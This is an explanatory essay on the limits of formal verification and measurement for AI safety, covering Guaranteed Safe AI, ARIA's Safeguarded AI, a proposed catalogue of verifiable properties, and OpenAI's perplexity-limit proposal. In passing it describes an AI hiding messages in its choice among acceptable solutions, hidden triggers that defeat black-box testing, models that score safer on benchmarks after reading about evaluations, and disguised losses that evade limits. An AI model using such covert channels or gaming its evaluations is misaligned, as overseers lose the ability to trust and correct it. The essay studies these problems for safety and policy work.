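Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs about the physical world will cover only rough approximations of it, over short periods. One example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers proved that the program would run as designed, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson also argues that accurate predictions would require impossibly detailed data about the starting conditions.

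*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model can predict that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees without including the position of every molecule, and that prediction is precise enough if 50 degrees is safe. Martinez Suñe adds that the programme does not have to guarantee a failure rate of zero, since a specification can allow a small probability of harm.

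The two sides disagree most clearly about biology. Dickson doubts that anyone will build a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make anything dangerous, because predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body in great detail. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a verifier would only need to test each protein in the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no combination lets the virus enter a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. This check is incomplete, because it would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it is sound only for infection. The machine would need a separate check for DNA sequences that encode toxins.

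Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a safety proof has to cover every route to harm, while an attacker needs to understand only one. People may also be unable to check an AI's own model of the world.

Steve Omohundro, one of the programme's co-authors, replied to Dickson that engineers can design new systems so that proofs are possible, much as Melo and colleagues argue. His immediate aim is to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI. Another critic asked how anyone could specify that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server by sending it ordinary requests. To prove this, a verifier would need a model of every server that the program might contact. Omohundro's approach avoids this problem by proving instead that no request can break the server.

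People are harder to model than servers, and a commenter on the reply asked how one could build a sound approximation of human psychology or specify that an AI won't exploit it. The reply itself describes the approach as unsuitable for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation, and recommends it for areas with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains.

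Another commenter rejected the idea of useful sound approximations and added that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. Monitoring is still useful because the guarantee is conditional. In the car example, a monitor that measured the braking distance would detect ice and show that the proof no longer applied.

Critics also worry that an AI could hide a harmful message in a solution that passes every check. If 1,024 solutions are acceptable, the AI's choice among them can carry ten bits of information. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one, so that the AI must either provide it or decline to answer. Many practical tasks, such as designing a building, have no unique solution. For those, developers could only limit how much information the choice carries.

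Finally, Dickson asks how a buyer can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Cryptographic signatures can link a proof to a particular system, but the buyer then has to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

### What the programme has built

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could work in the physical economy under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

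In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained that ordinary commercial models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the abilities the programme had planned to develop. ARIA has since cancelled that work and moved £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and now prioritises cybersecurity. Ammann, the current director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

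The physical application that ARIA's programme page describes in most detail, pharmaceutical supply chains, is still at an early stage. The team working on it has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their work and begun developing products with industrial partners.

The evidence from software is stronger. In HACMS, an earlier American military programme, researchers used components with machine-checked proofs, including the operating system core seL4. According to Ammann, these components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The proofs required a lot of human work, but AI is now reducing it. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

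### When proofs become cheap

AI systems can now find and formalise proofs that experts had sought for decades. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open mathematical problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding them would cost about $2,000 in computing at its usual prices. OpenAI's model then translated each argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

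In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means the best possible method for multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. OpenAI also formalised this result in Lean.

A cautious verifier can certify more systems when proofs take less work to produce. The controller described earlier, which searches for an hour for a proof that a program is harmless, will block fewer harmless programs if an AI does the searching. Nobody has to trust that AI, because the controller checks any proof it finds. Developers could also ask an AI to write new software together with a proof, which used to be too expensive for most projects.

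A proof checker can't determine whether a specification expresses what people want. For example, if a developer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. The developer also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will need to concentrate on checking specifications and assumptions.

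The matrix multiplication result shows that even experts' specifications need careful reading. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) compares the theorem in OpenAI's manuscript with its Lean version. The manuscript covers methods that use division, but the Lean version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The difference matters little here, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't affect the exponent over infinite number systems. But Lean would have accepted the proof even if the difference had mattered.

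Checking the proof again does not solve this problem. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt the Lean files behind a supporting theorem and ran them through two separate proof checkers. This makes it less likely that a bug in one checker hid a mistake, but both checkers check the proof against the same formal statement.

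The undecidability theorems hold even if proofs become easy to produce, because a search for proofs is an algorithm, however capable the AI that runs it. For any sound controller that relies on such a search, someone can write a harmless program that it blocks.

A better prover also can't help when even the shortest proof is long. Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to differ. If so, for every method of proof, there are true claims of the form "this circuit never outputs X" whose shortest proofs grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the circuit.

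## Building a catalogue of which properties can be measured

An auditor who wants to know whether a particular property of a system can be measured has to search through theorems from several fields and check whether each theorem's assumptions fit the system. With a good catalogue, the auditor could look up the property instead.

### Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey

The nearest existing catalogue is the survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy. Its main table lists 44 named results and sorts them by mechanism.

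| Mechanism | Source of the impossibility | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The task leads to a logical contradiction | 15 |
| Induction | The conclusion goes beyond the available data | 13 |
| Indistinguishability | Different cases look the same to the observer | 7 |
| Trade-offs | The requirements conflict | 5 |
| Intractability | The computation takes too long | 4 |

The survey marks eight of the 44 as unproved and another five as proved without full rigour, which leaves 31 with rigorous proofs.

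The table gives each result's name, source, proof status, mechanism and domain. It is organized by theorem rather than by property, so a reader looking up a property such as "never outputs X" must already know that Rice's theorem covers it. It also has no columns for the class of systems, what the verifier can access, or which changes would restore a guarantee. For example, the row on containment doesn't show that a controller can be perfectly safe if it is allowed to block some harmless programs.

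Brcic's earlier, less formal list, *Impossibility theorems in AI*, includes a warning from the computer scientist Richard Lipton. A proof that no method of a certain kind can solve a problem is a reason to look at other kinds of method. Lipton complains that researchers are often careless about whether the methods such a proof rules out include everything someone might try.

### Later catalogues

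*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) presents sixteen results in a more practical format. Each entry gives a boundary that a designer can compute from observable features of the system, the performance lost by crossing it, and a rule for what to do instead. One entry covers systems that retrieve documents and then write an answer from them. If such a system has k stages, an evaluator needs at least k independent scores to work out which stage failed.

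Guo's main theorem limits how many reasoning steps a language model can carry out reliably. The designer should hand tasks that need more steps to an external tool. Guo reports limits of 19 to 31 steps for twelve models, but these numbers come from a formula fitted to measurements, 2.74 × ln(layers) × √ln(width). The theorem gives only an upper bound that contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't produce a number for any model. For GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, the formula gives about 23 steps, close to Guo's estimate of 24. A catalogue should list the theorem and the formula separately, because the formula could fail for a new model without contradicting the theorem.

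Guo's catalogue covers only the thesis's own results. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) instead catalogues positive guarantees. It lists 22 types of certificate for systems built around language models, with a standard card for reporting them.

### Defining an entry

An entry is useful only if its definition is precise enough to prove or refute. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, offers a formal definition that falls short of this. It starts with an AI system A, its possible inputs I, its possible outputs O and a set of safety criteria C. U is a set of advanced capabilities that the system might turn out to have, and P(U) is the set of all subsets of U. Monitorability is the ability to predict these capabilities accurately for any input, written

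M(A): I → P(U)

If U contains two capabilities, such as writing computer viruses and designing biological ones, M assigns each input one of four predictions: neither, only the first, only the second, or both.

A monitor that always predicts "neither" also fits this formula, so the definition depends on what "accurately" means. Yampolskiy calls monitorability high if the predictions have "a high degree of accuracy and confidence" for all inputs, but sets no threshold. The safety criteria C never appear in the formula. The definition also doesn't specify what the monitor can observe, when it must make its prediction or how much computation it may use.

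Yampolskiy treats the number of possible combinations of capabilities as a sign of how hard monitoring is. Twenty capabilities have more than a million combinations, but a monitor can cover them all with 20 yes-or-no predictions, one for each capability. The number of combinations matters only if all 20 predictions have to be right at once. A monitor that is right about each capability 95% of the time, with independent errors, is right about all 20 only 36% of the time.

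A more precise entry might specify 20 tasks and a particular kind of training run. The monitor can query the half-trained model for one week. It then predicts, for each task, whether the finished model will succeed in more than half of its attempts, and it must be right in at least 95% of training runs. An experiment could test whether a monitor can do this, and the answer might differ between tasks. Yampolskiy concludes that high monitorability is impossible for advanced AI but accepts that some specific capabilities may be predictable. With definitions this precise, the catalogue can list those two claims as separate entries, and both can be true.

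### Nine fields

A complete entry has nine fields:

1. *Property*: the exact condition or quantity.
2. *Systems*: the class that the verifier has to handle.
3. *Inputs*: which ones the claim covers, and how likely each is if the claim involves probability.
4. *Access*: what the verifier can see and do.
5. *Strength of the answer*: exact, one-sided (able to confirm only "yes" or only "no"), statistical, or none.
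6. *Cost*: the queries, samples, time and memory required.
7. *Assumptions*: anything else that the result depends on, such as P ≠ NP.
8. *Status*: whether the result has a computer-checked proof, a proof on paper, a disputed proof or only experimental support.
9. *Weakest change*: the smallest change that would restore a guarantee.

A guarantee's usefulness can depend on the inputs. One certificate in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* limits how much editing a text can change the numbers that represent the text inside a model. The certificate is always sound, but its main condition held for only 20–30% of short adversarial queries, compared with 98–100% of long paragraphs.

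Labels such as "white-box" are too vague to describe an auditor's access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data in white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines it as full access to a model's internal activity, gradients and logits (the scores it gives to possible next tokens). An auditor with the weights but no training data would have white-box access only under the second definition. Listing exactly what the auditor has, including any limits, is safer. The second paper notes that query caps can make results statistically meaningless, and that a deployed system's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do.

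A small difference in an auditor's access to a model can greatly change how many runs a measurement takes. If the model's next token is X with a probability of one in a million, an auditor who sees only outputs needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing X, while an auditor who can see the probabilities needs only one run.

The strength field should also state whether a verifier may decline to answer. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) considers a monitor that collects evidence from several computers about whether a system broke a rule. An adversary can block some of the evidence, so two runs can look identical to the monitor when the system broke the rule in only one. If the monitor must answer by a deadline and never give a false alarm or a false all-clear, it needs a third verdict, such as "unknown".

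Measuring a property often takes more than one kind of resource. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) studies how an auditor can check statistics that a model's owner reports. An auditor with black-box access to real-world records needs about 1/g² records to detect a discrepancy of size g, but only about 1/g model runs. Ignoring constant factors, detecting a discrepancy of 0.01 takes 10,000 records and 100 runs. If a program generates the records and the parties can choose its random seeds, about 100 calls to that program can replace the 10,000 records.

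A test that uses few queries may also need a lot of preparation. According to *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026), an auditor may need exponentially many queries to find out which of many nearly optimal policies an agent follows. An auditor who already has a list of representative policies, and a set of situations that distinguishes them, needs only one query per situation. The paper doesn't claim that anyone can produce such a list efficiently for every environment, so the catalogue entry should include how much work it takes to produce the list.

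The fields also distinguish obstacles that can share a label. Gumbau Mezquita uses "unverifiability" both for undecidable questions and for decidable questions about one fixed, finite system that are intractable in the worst case. A better algorithm may overcome intractability, but not undecidability.

A researcher can fill in the last field by relaxing a theorem's conditions one at a time, as Mattsson and colleagues do for their theorem about advice to attackers and defenders. One condition is that the AI cannot distinguish attackers from defenders. Developers could relax this by screening users, or the AI could ask follow-up questions that a real defender would find easier to answer. Both methods fail if attackers can easily imitate defenders.

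Mattsson and colleagues also describe a game with four equally likely situations, in which partial information helps the defender more than full information. A defender who knows the situation can always win in two of them, and an attacker who knows it can always win in the other two. The AI knows the situation but can speak only in public. If it always announces the situation, the defender wins half the time, the same as with no announcements. If it announces only the two situations that favour the defender, the defender wins 75% of the time.

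There may be no single weakest change, because some changes, such as narrowing the class of systems and tolerating rare errors, can't be ranked against each other. In that case, an entry should list both. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* suggests another common option, verifying individual cases instead of everything a system might do.

### Filling in entries from other entries

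Three rules let a researcher derive new entries from existing ones.

A reduction can show that one property is at least as hard to measure as another. If a method for measuring property B would also provide a method for measuring property A, then B is at least as hard as A. For example, a method for deciding whether a program never outputs X would also solve the halting problem, so "never outputs X" is undecidable. The reduction has to start from the problem already known to be hard. A programmer can turn "does this text contain X?" into a halting question by writing a program that searches the text and halts only if it finds X, but this doesn't make searching a text hard.

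Reductions also have conditions. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* extends its theorem about halting to the question of whether a program enters a harmful state. The program in the proof starts by running an AI system, so if the system entered a harmful state, the program would too, whatever it did next. The extended theorem therefore applies only to AI systems that don't enter harmful states.

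The second rule is that more access never makes a task harder, because a verifier can ignore what it doesn't need. An impossibility proof for white-box access therefore also applies to black-box access, and a method that works with black-box access also works with white-box access. The rule applies only if one kind of access includes everything in the other, so it doesn't help when one auditor has the weights but no data from real use and another has the data but no weights.

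The third rule is that a method that works for a class of systems also works for every class within it. Conversely, an impossibility result for a class applies to every class that contains it. The result may not apply to narrower classes, which is why developers can still certify systems that they design to be verifiable.

This rule does not extend to inputs. Suppose every program in a class outputs X on exactly one input, which is written at the top of the program. A verifier for "never outputs X on any input" can reject every program in the class. A verifier for "never outputs X on an input that describes a halting program" would have to solve the halting problem, even though this property covers fewer inputs.

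A few entries can imply many others. Verifying ReLU networks is coNP-complete with white-box access, so verification is at least as hard for any class that contains them, such as networks that combine ReLUs with attention. Random testing can estimate the failure rate of any fixed system with black-box access, so it also works with white-box access and for every narrower class. If these implications show that a task is both possible and impossible, either an entry is wrong or two entries use the same name for different properties.

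The rules don't cover combinations of guarantees. Guo looked for ways to combine results from four areas of AI, which form six pairs. The thesis has a proof for one pair and describes obstacles for another, but the other four remain open.

### Searching for new entries by computer

Researchers in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, have used computers to discover impossibility theorems. Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, looked at ways of ranking sets of objects for a person who will receive one object from a set but can't choose which. Two principles seem reasonable:

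- *Dominance*: adding an object that is better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one that is worse than everything in it makes the set worse.
- *Independence*: if one set is better than another, adding the same new object to both doesn't reverse their order.

Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved in 1984 that no ranking can satisfy both principles if there are six or more objects. Together, the principles imply that every set is exactly as good as the pair of its best and worst members, which leads to a contradiction.

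Geist and Endriss automated the search for impossibility results about ranking sets of objects. For a fixed number of objects, their program translates the principles a ranking should satisfy into a logical formula, with one variable for each statement of the form "set A is at least as good as set B". Eight objects form 255 non-empty sets, which gives about 65,000 variables. If a SAT solver finds that no assignment of true or false to the variables makes the formula true, no ranking satisfies all the principles. A separate theorem shows that, for principles of a certain logical form, an impossibility for a small number of objects also holds for every larger number.

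The program searched about a million combinations of 20 principles and found 84 impossibility theorems, none of which contained an unnecessary principle. One theorem showed a conflict among four principles that an earlier paper had claimed were consistent.

More recently, *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) used similar methods to study rules that combine voters' rankings of four or more options into one ranking. When the number of voters is a multiple of four, no such rule can treat all voters equally, respect unanimous preferences and never reward a voter for lying. A SAT solver proved two small cases, and Lederer extended them to larger ones by induction. A readable proof of just one small case takes more than 20 pages, so the proof checker Isabelle verified the whole theorem. Lederer also lists positive results next to the negative ones, as the last field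 of a catalogue entry should. For instance, with three options or fewer, choosing the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' rankings meets all three requirements.

AI systems now assist with these searches. A division of items meets the fairness standard *EFX* if nobody would prefer another person's share after any one item is removed from it. In *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026), a SAT solver found a case where no division meets this standard, and AI models later helped find a simpler case.

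SAT solvers become slow when there are many voters, so *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025) uses mixed-integer linear programming instead. For AI, automated search is best suited to conflicts between requirements, such as fairness criteria or conditions for a shutdown button. A researcher would still have to prove that a conflict in a small case extends to larger ones. Searching small cases can't reveal undecidability, because every question about a finite number of cases is decidable.

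### Eleven sample entries

The table below brings together theorems from the earlier sections in a form that no published catalogue uses. It combines some of the nine fields so that each entry fits on one line.

| Property | Systems and inputs | Access | Strongest answer | Cost, assumptions and status | A change that helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never outputs X | ReLU networks, bounded inputs | White-box | Exact | No fast method unless P = NP | Allow the verifier to reject some safe networks |
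| Never outputs X | All programs, all inputs | White-box | One-sided: confirms violations | Proved undecidable | Filter every output |
| Outputs X on less than a share p of inputs in real use | Any fixed system | Black-box, with random inputs from real use | Statistical | About 3/p clean tests for 95% confidence | None needed |
| Outputs X on less than a share p of inputs in real use | Systems that may have hidden triggers | Black-box, with test inputs only | None | Proved for worst-case systems | Sample inputs from real use |
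| Which reward an agent pursues | Every combination of planner and reward | The agent's complete policy | None | Proved | Assume which actions are mistakes |
| Legg and Hutter's intelligence score | All computable environments | Black-box | Estimates with unknown error | Incomputable, and depends on the reference machine | Agree on a weighted list of environments |
| Same precision and error rates for two groups | Classifiers with true and false positives, unequal base rates | Any | Exact: impossible | Proved | Let one measure differ |
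| Whether a small rise in one feature raises the output | Flexible models, such as ReLU networks | Only SHAP or Integrated Gradients values | None better than guessing | Proved for the worst case | Query the model at nearby inputs |
| A higher proxy reward never means a lower true reward | Finite environments, all stochastic policies | Both reward functions | Exact: true only for trivial or equivalent proxies | Proved for non-trivial true rewards | Restrict the agent to a suitable finite set of policies |
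| Never violates corrigibility | All agents and environments, unlimited time | White-box | One-sided: confirms violations | Proved undecidable | Check a fixed number of steps |
| A successor never outputs X | Successors that run any program with a safety proof in PA | White-box | None, if the proof must be in PA | Assumes that PA is consistent | Add the axiom that PA is consistent |

### A margin that changes the verdict

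A small change to the property can alter every other field in its catalogue entry. For Agarwal's classifier, one query at 0.05 always shows whether the parameter is below 0.05, but no finite number of queries always shows whether it is *at most* 0.05. A similar problem arises when a regulator limits how often a system may fail.

Suppose a rule allows a system to output X on at most 1 in 128 of its possible inputs. The system is a circuit with 300 input bits, and the auditor can see every gate. This is still an intractable problem in the worst case. From any logical formula with 293 variables, an engineer can build a circuit that works as follows:

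1. If the first seven bits are all 1, it outputs X. This covers exactly 1 in 128 inputs.
2. If the first seven bits are all 0, it evaluates the formula on the other 293 bits and outputs X if the formula is true.
3. Otherwise, it doesn't output X.

If no assignment makes the formula true, the circuit outputs X on exactly 1 in 128 inputs and satisfies the rule. Any assignment that does make it true raises that share slightly, which violates the rule. The same construction works for formulas of any size, so a fast method for checking the rule would solve SAT quickly.

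Now suppose the regulator adds a margin. A system should pass if the share is at most 1 in 128 and fail if it is at least 2 in 128, but either verdict is acceptable in between. The regulator also accepts a 5% chance of a wrong verdict. The auditor can then run the system on 2,560 random inputs and pass it if at most 29 produce X. A system at 1 in 128 produces X 20 times on average and has about a 2% chance of failing. A system at 2 in 128 produces X 40 times on average and has about a 4% chance of passing.

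| Field | Exact limit | Limit with a margin |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Outputs X on at most 1 in 128 inputs | The same, but either verdict is acceptable between 1 and 2 in 128 |
| Systems | All circuits | Any fixed system that always answers |
| Inputs | All inputs of a given length, equally likely | The same |
| Access | White-box | Black-box |
| Strength | Exact | Statistical, with at most a 5% chance of error |
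| Cost | No fast method | 2,560 runs, whatever the system's size |
| Assumptions | P ≠ NP | Independent random inputs |
| Status | Proved by the construction above | Calculated from the binomial distribution |
| Weakest change | Add a margin and accept rare errors | None needed |

An auditor with black-box access needs both the margin and the tolerance for error. With only the margin, an auditor who never sees X has to try more than 98% of all inputs before ruling out that 2 in 128 of them produce X. With only the tolerance, the auditor may have to detect a difference of 1 in 2^300. Reading the circuit wouldn't solve this second problem, because a fast method that was usually right about every circuit would give a fast randomised method for SAT.

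With a margin, the verdict for systems between the two limits depends partly on chance. A margin also can't help an auditor certify that a system never outputs X, because a margin above zero would permit some outputs of X.

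## Using impossibility results in safety and policy decisions

Adding a margin to a legal limit is a modest use of an impossibility result. Some researchers draw much stronger conclusions from such results, including that nobody can keep advanced AI safe.

### Yampolskiy on control

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI and can at best hope for "Safer AI". He warns that humanity may get only one chance with a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, so engineers may not be able to learn from accidents as they do with most technologies. Where extinction is possible, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He also notes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in it, yet nobody has shown that AI control is solvable. On this view, developers should have to show that they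 can control a superintelligence before they build it.

High stakes and a lack of evidence are enough to justify placing the burden of proof on developers, even without an impossibility theorem. The theorems are relevant to what developers should have to prove. Requiring them to prove that a system of unlimited generality will never cause harm amounts to a ban. A ban may be the right policy, but its supporters should defend it as a ban.

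Even partial safety seems valuable. Lowering the chance of extinction from 10% to 0.1% would prevent about 800 million expected deaths among people alive today.

Yampolskiy studies the hardest case because a solution to it would also cover easier ones, but a failure there leaves the easier ones open. He accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable and leaves the cases in between to future work. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it.

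### The search for a theorem about lasting safety

Remmelt Ellen, Forrest Landry and others in the Limits to Control group hope to prove that no artificial general intelligence (AGI) can stay safe in the long term. Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* outlines a plan to first establish limits on every possible method of controlling an AGI, then show that the AGI's interactions with the world converge on unsafe conditions that no method within those limits can prevent. Such a theorem would be stronger than a limit on verifiers, because it would show that no system has the desired property. It would also use a very low standard of safety, requiring only that the Earth's environment stay within the range humans need to survive.

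The outline so far has aims and definitions but no theorem or proof, and the definitions raise difficulties. "Long term" means forever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000 each year, the total risk would be about 10% over a thousand years but more than 99.99% over 100,000. A theorem about "forever" could therefore be true even if the next thousand years were fairly safe.

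Ellen also defines an AGI as a system that can always modify itself, and for which it is undecidable whether its builders alone determined its intentions. This definition assumes part of the conclusion. It also applies "undecidable" to a single system, although the term describes a question about a whole class of systems. A developer could respond by building a general system that cannot modify its own safety filter, and the theorem might not cover that system.

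Finally, Ellen writes that controlling an AGI in practice requires detecting and modelling its effects internally. But the backup controller in the earlier car example keeps the car from hitting obstacles without modelling the AI. Proving this claim about AGI would require showing why no such arrangement can work for an AGI.

### Großmann on continuing risk management

Großmann concludes, more moderately, that nobody can certify an AI system as aligned once and for all, so safety has to be a continuing process. The argument rests partly on the theorems about verification and partly on the point that harm depends on a system's surroundings, which a certificate of the system does not describe.

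One example is predictive policing. If a program sends more police to an area, they observe more crime there, so the program sends still more. Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that this can become a runaway feedback loop even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Another example is an AI that helps design a protein for a medicine. The help is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar protein interaction.

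Guarantees about individual systems also do not always carry over to groups. Two assistants might each be proven never to output a particular password, but if one outputs the first half and the other outputs the second, anyone who reads both has the password.

These are good reasons to keep checking systems after release, but some certificates last. A proof that a filter removes X from every message stays valid as long as the filter and the computer work as described. But the assumption that keeping X out of each message prevents harm can stop being true. A regulator could therefore accept the proof permanently and require developers to review the assumption every year.

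### Where the inferences fail

The main reply to pessimism about AI safety is that engineers have never had what the theorems rule out, which is a perfect verifier for very broad classes of systems. They choose designs that they can analyse, add safety margins and accept a small, stated risk. Their experience shows that useful assurance doesn't require a perfect general method, but the comparison has limits. An AI system, unlike a bridge, may search for its own weak points, and engineers understand steel much better than anyone understands a large neural network.

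Even when no general method can verify a property for every system, it may be possible to prove it for a particular one, so an impossibility result doesn't show that no system is safe. For example, no algorithm can solve every polynomial equation in whole numbers, but x + 3 = 5 is easy to solve. Similarly, a developer can prove that a particular filtered program never outputs X.

How strongly a missing safety proof suggests that a system is unsafe depends on how often the verifier certifies safe systems. Suppose 90 of 100 systems are safe, and a sound verifier certifies 45 of them. Of the other 55 systems, 45 are safe, so a system without a certificate has an 82% chance of being safe. If the verifier instead certified 89 of the safe systems, only one of the remaining 11 would be safe, and a missing certificate would be a serious warning.

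Optimists are mistaken when they treat passing tests as a guarantee that a model is safe. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a model's score can overstate how safe it is in real use.

### The perplexity proposal

A dispute between two leading AI companies shows how these distinctions can help with a policy decision. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on capability limits for their models and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

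During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For n tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ)/n

This average is also called the pretraining loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average, and lower scores are better. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

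OpenAI measures its models on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The first column below comes from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other numbers follow from it if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token (geometric mean) | What OpenAI associates with it |
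|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Further transformative abilities, which it expects |

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen if a developer exceeded it.

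### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of Anthropic and published the company's pretraining losses, but described three drawbacks.

First, loss doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach them to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Any loss limit strict enough to stop o3 would also have stopped the less capable GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little in the almost three years between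 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly.

Kaplan also warns that developers could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. A simple calculation confirms this. Suppose a developer multiplies every probability by 0.9 and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the vocabulary. The tokens keep the same ranking, so a model that always picks the most likely token writes the same text. But its log-perplexity rises by about 0.1, which is more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a cruder example, in which a very capable model never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite.

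Kaplan's remaining concern is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models to act against their developers' intentions.

### The proposal as a catalogue entry

The fields of a catalogue entry distinguish the score from the danger that the limit is meant to prevent. Participants in the debate tend to treat these two properties as one.

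| Field | Loss stays above a limit | The model cannot do a listed dangerous task |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Models after pretraining | Finished models, with any tools and further training |
| Inputs | One fixed text | Every prompt that a user might try |
| Access | The probability of each token | The finished model, and permission to retrain it |
| Strength | Exact for that text | One-sided: a success confirms the ability |
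| Cost | One pass through the text | Grows with the number of tasks and methods tried |
| Assumptions | Unseen text, comparable tokens, no disguised scores | Testers bring out the model's full ability |
| Status | A direct calculation | Experimental |
| Weakest change | None needed | Claim only that specified methods fail |

A tester can measure the score with little text. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, about 86,000 independent tokens are enough to estimate the average loss to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the tester would need more, but still very few compared with the number used in training.

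Comparing different companies' models is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same text the same total probability, but one divides it into 25 tokens and the other into 20. If the first model's log-perplexity is 0.69, the second's is 0.86. Dividing the total log-probability by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference. Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could easily create a shared test text.

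The possibility of disguised scores is more serious because a high loss on unseen text doesn't show that a model predicts badly, even though a low loss shows that it predicts well. Auditors can therefore use the measurement to confirm that a developer has crossed the limit, but not that it has complied. To confirm compliance, they would need to read the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues also suggest briefly retraining the model to bring out any hidden ability. Even then, it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is an evasion or a genuine improvement.

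The limit can still be useful despite these problems. Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, so the two companies disagree less than it may seem. Larsen and colleagues favour even a simple perplexity limit, because it would slow development and people would probably discover blatant cheating. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the limit and could then advance very quickly once it ended.

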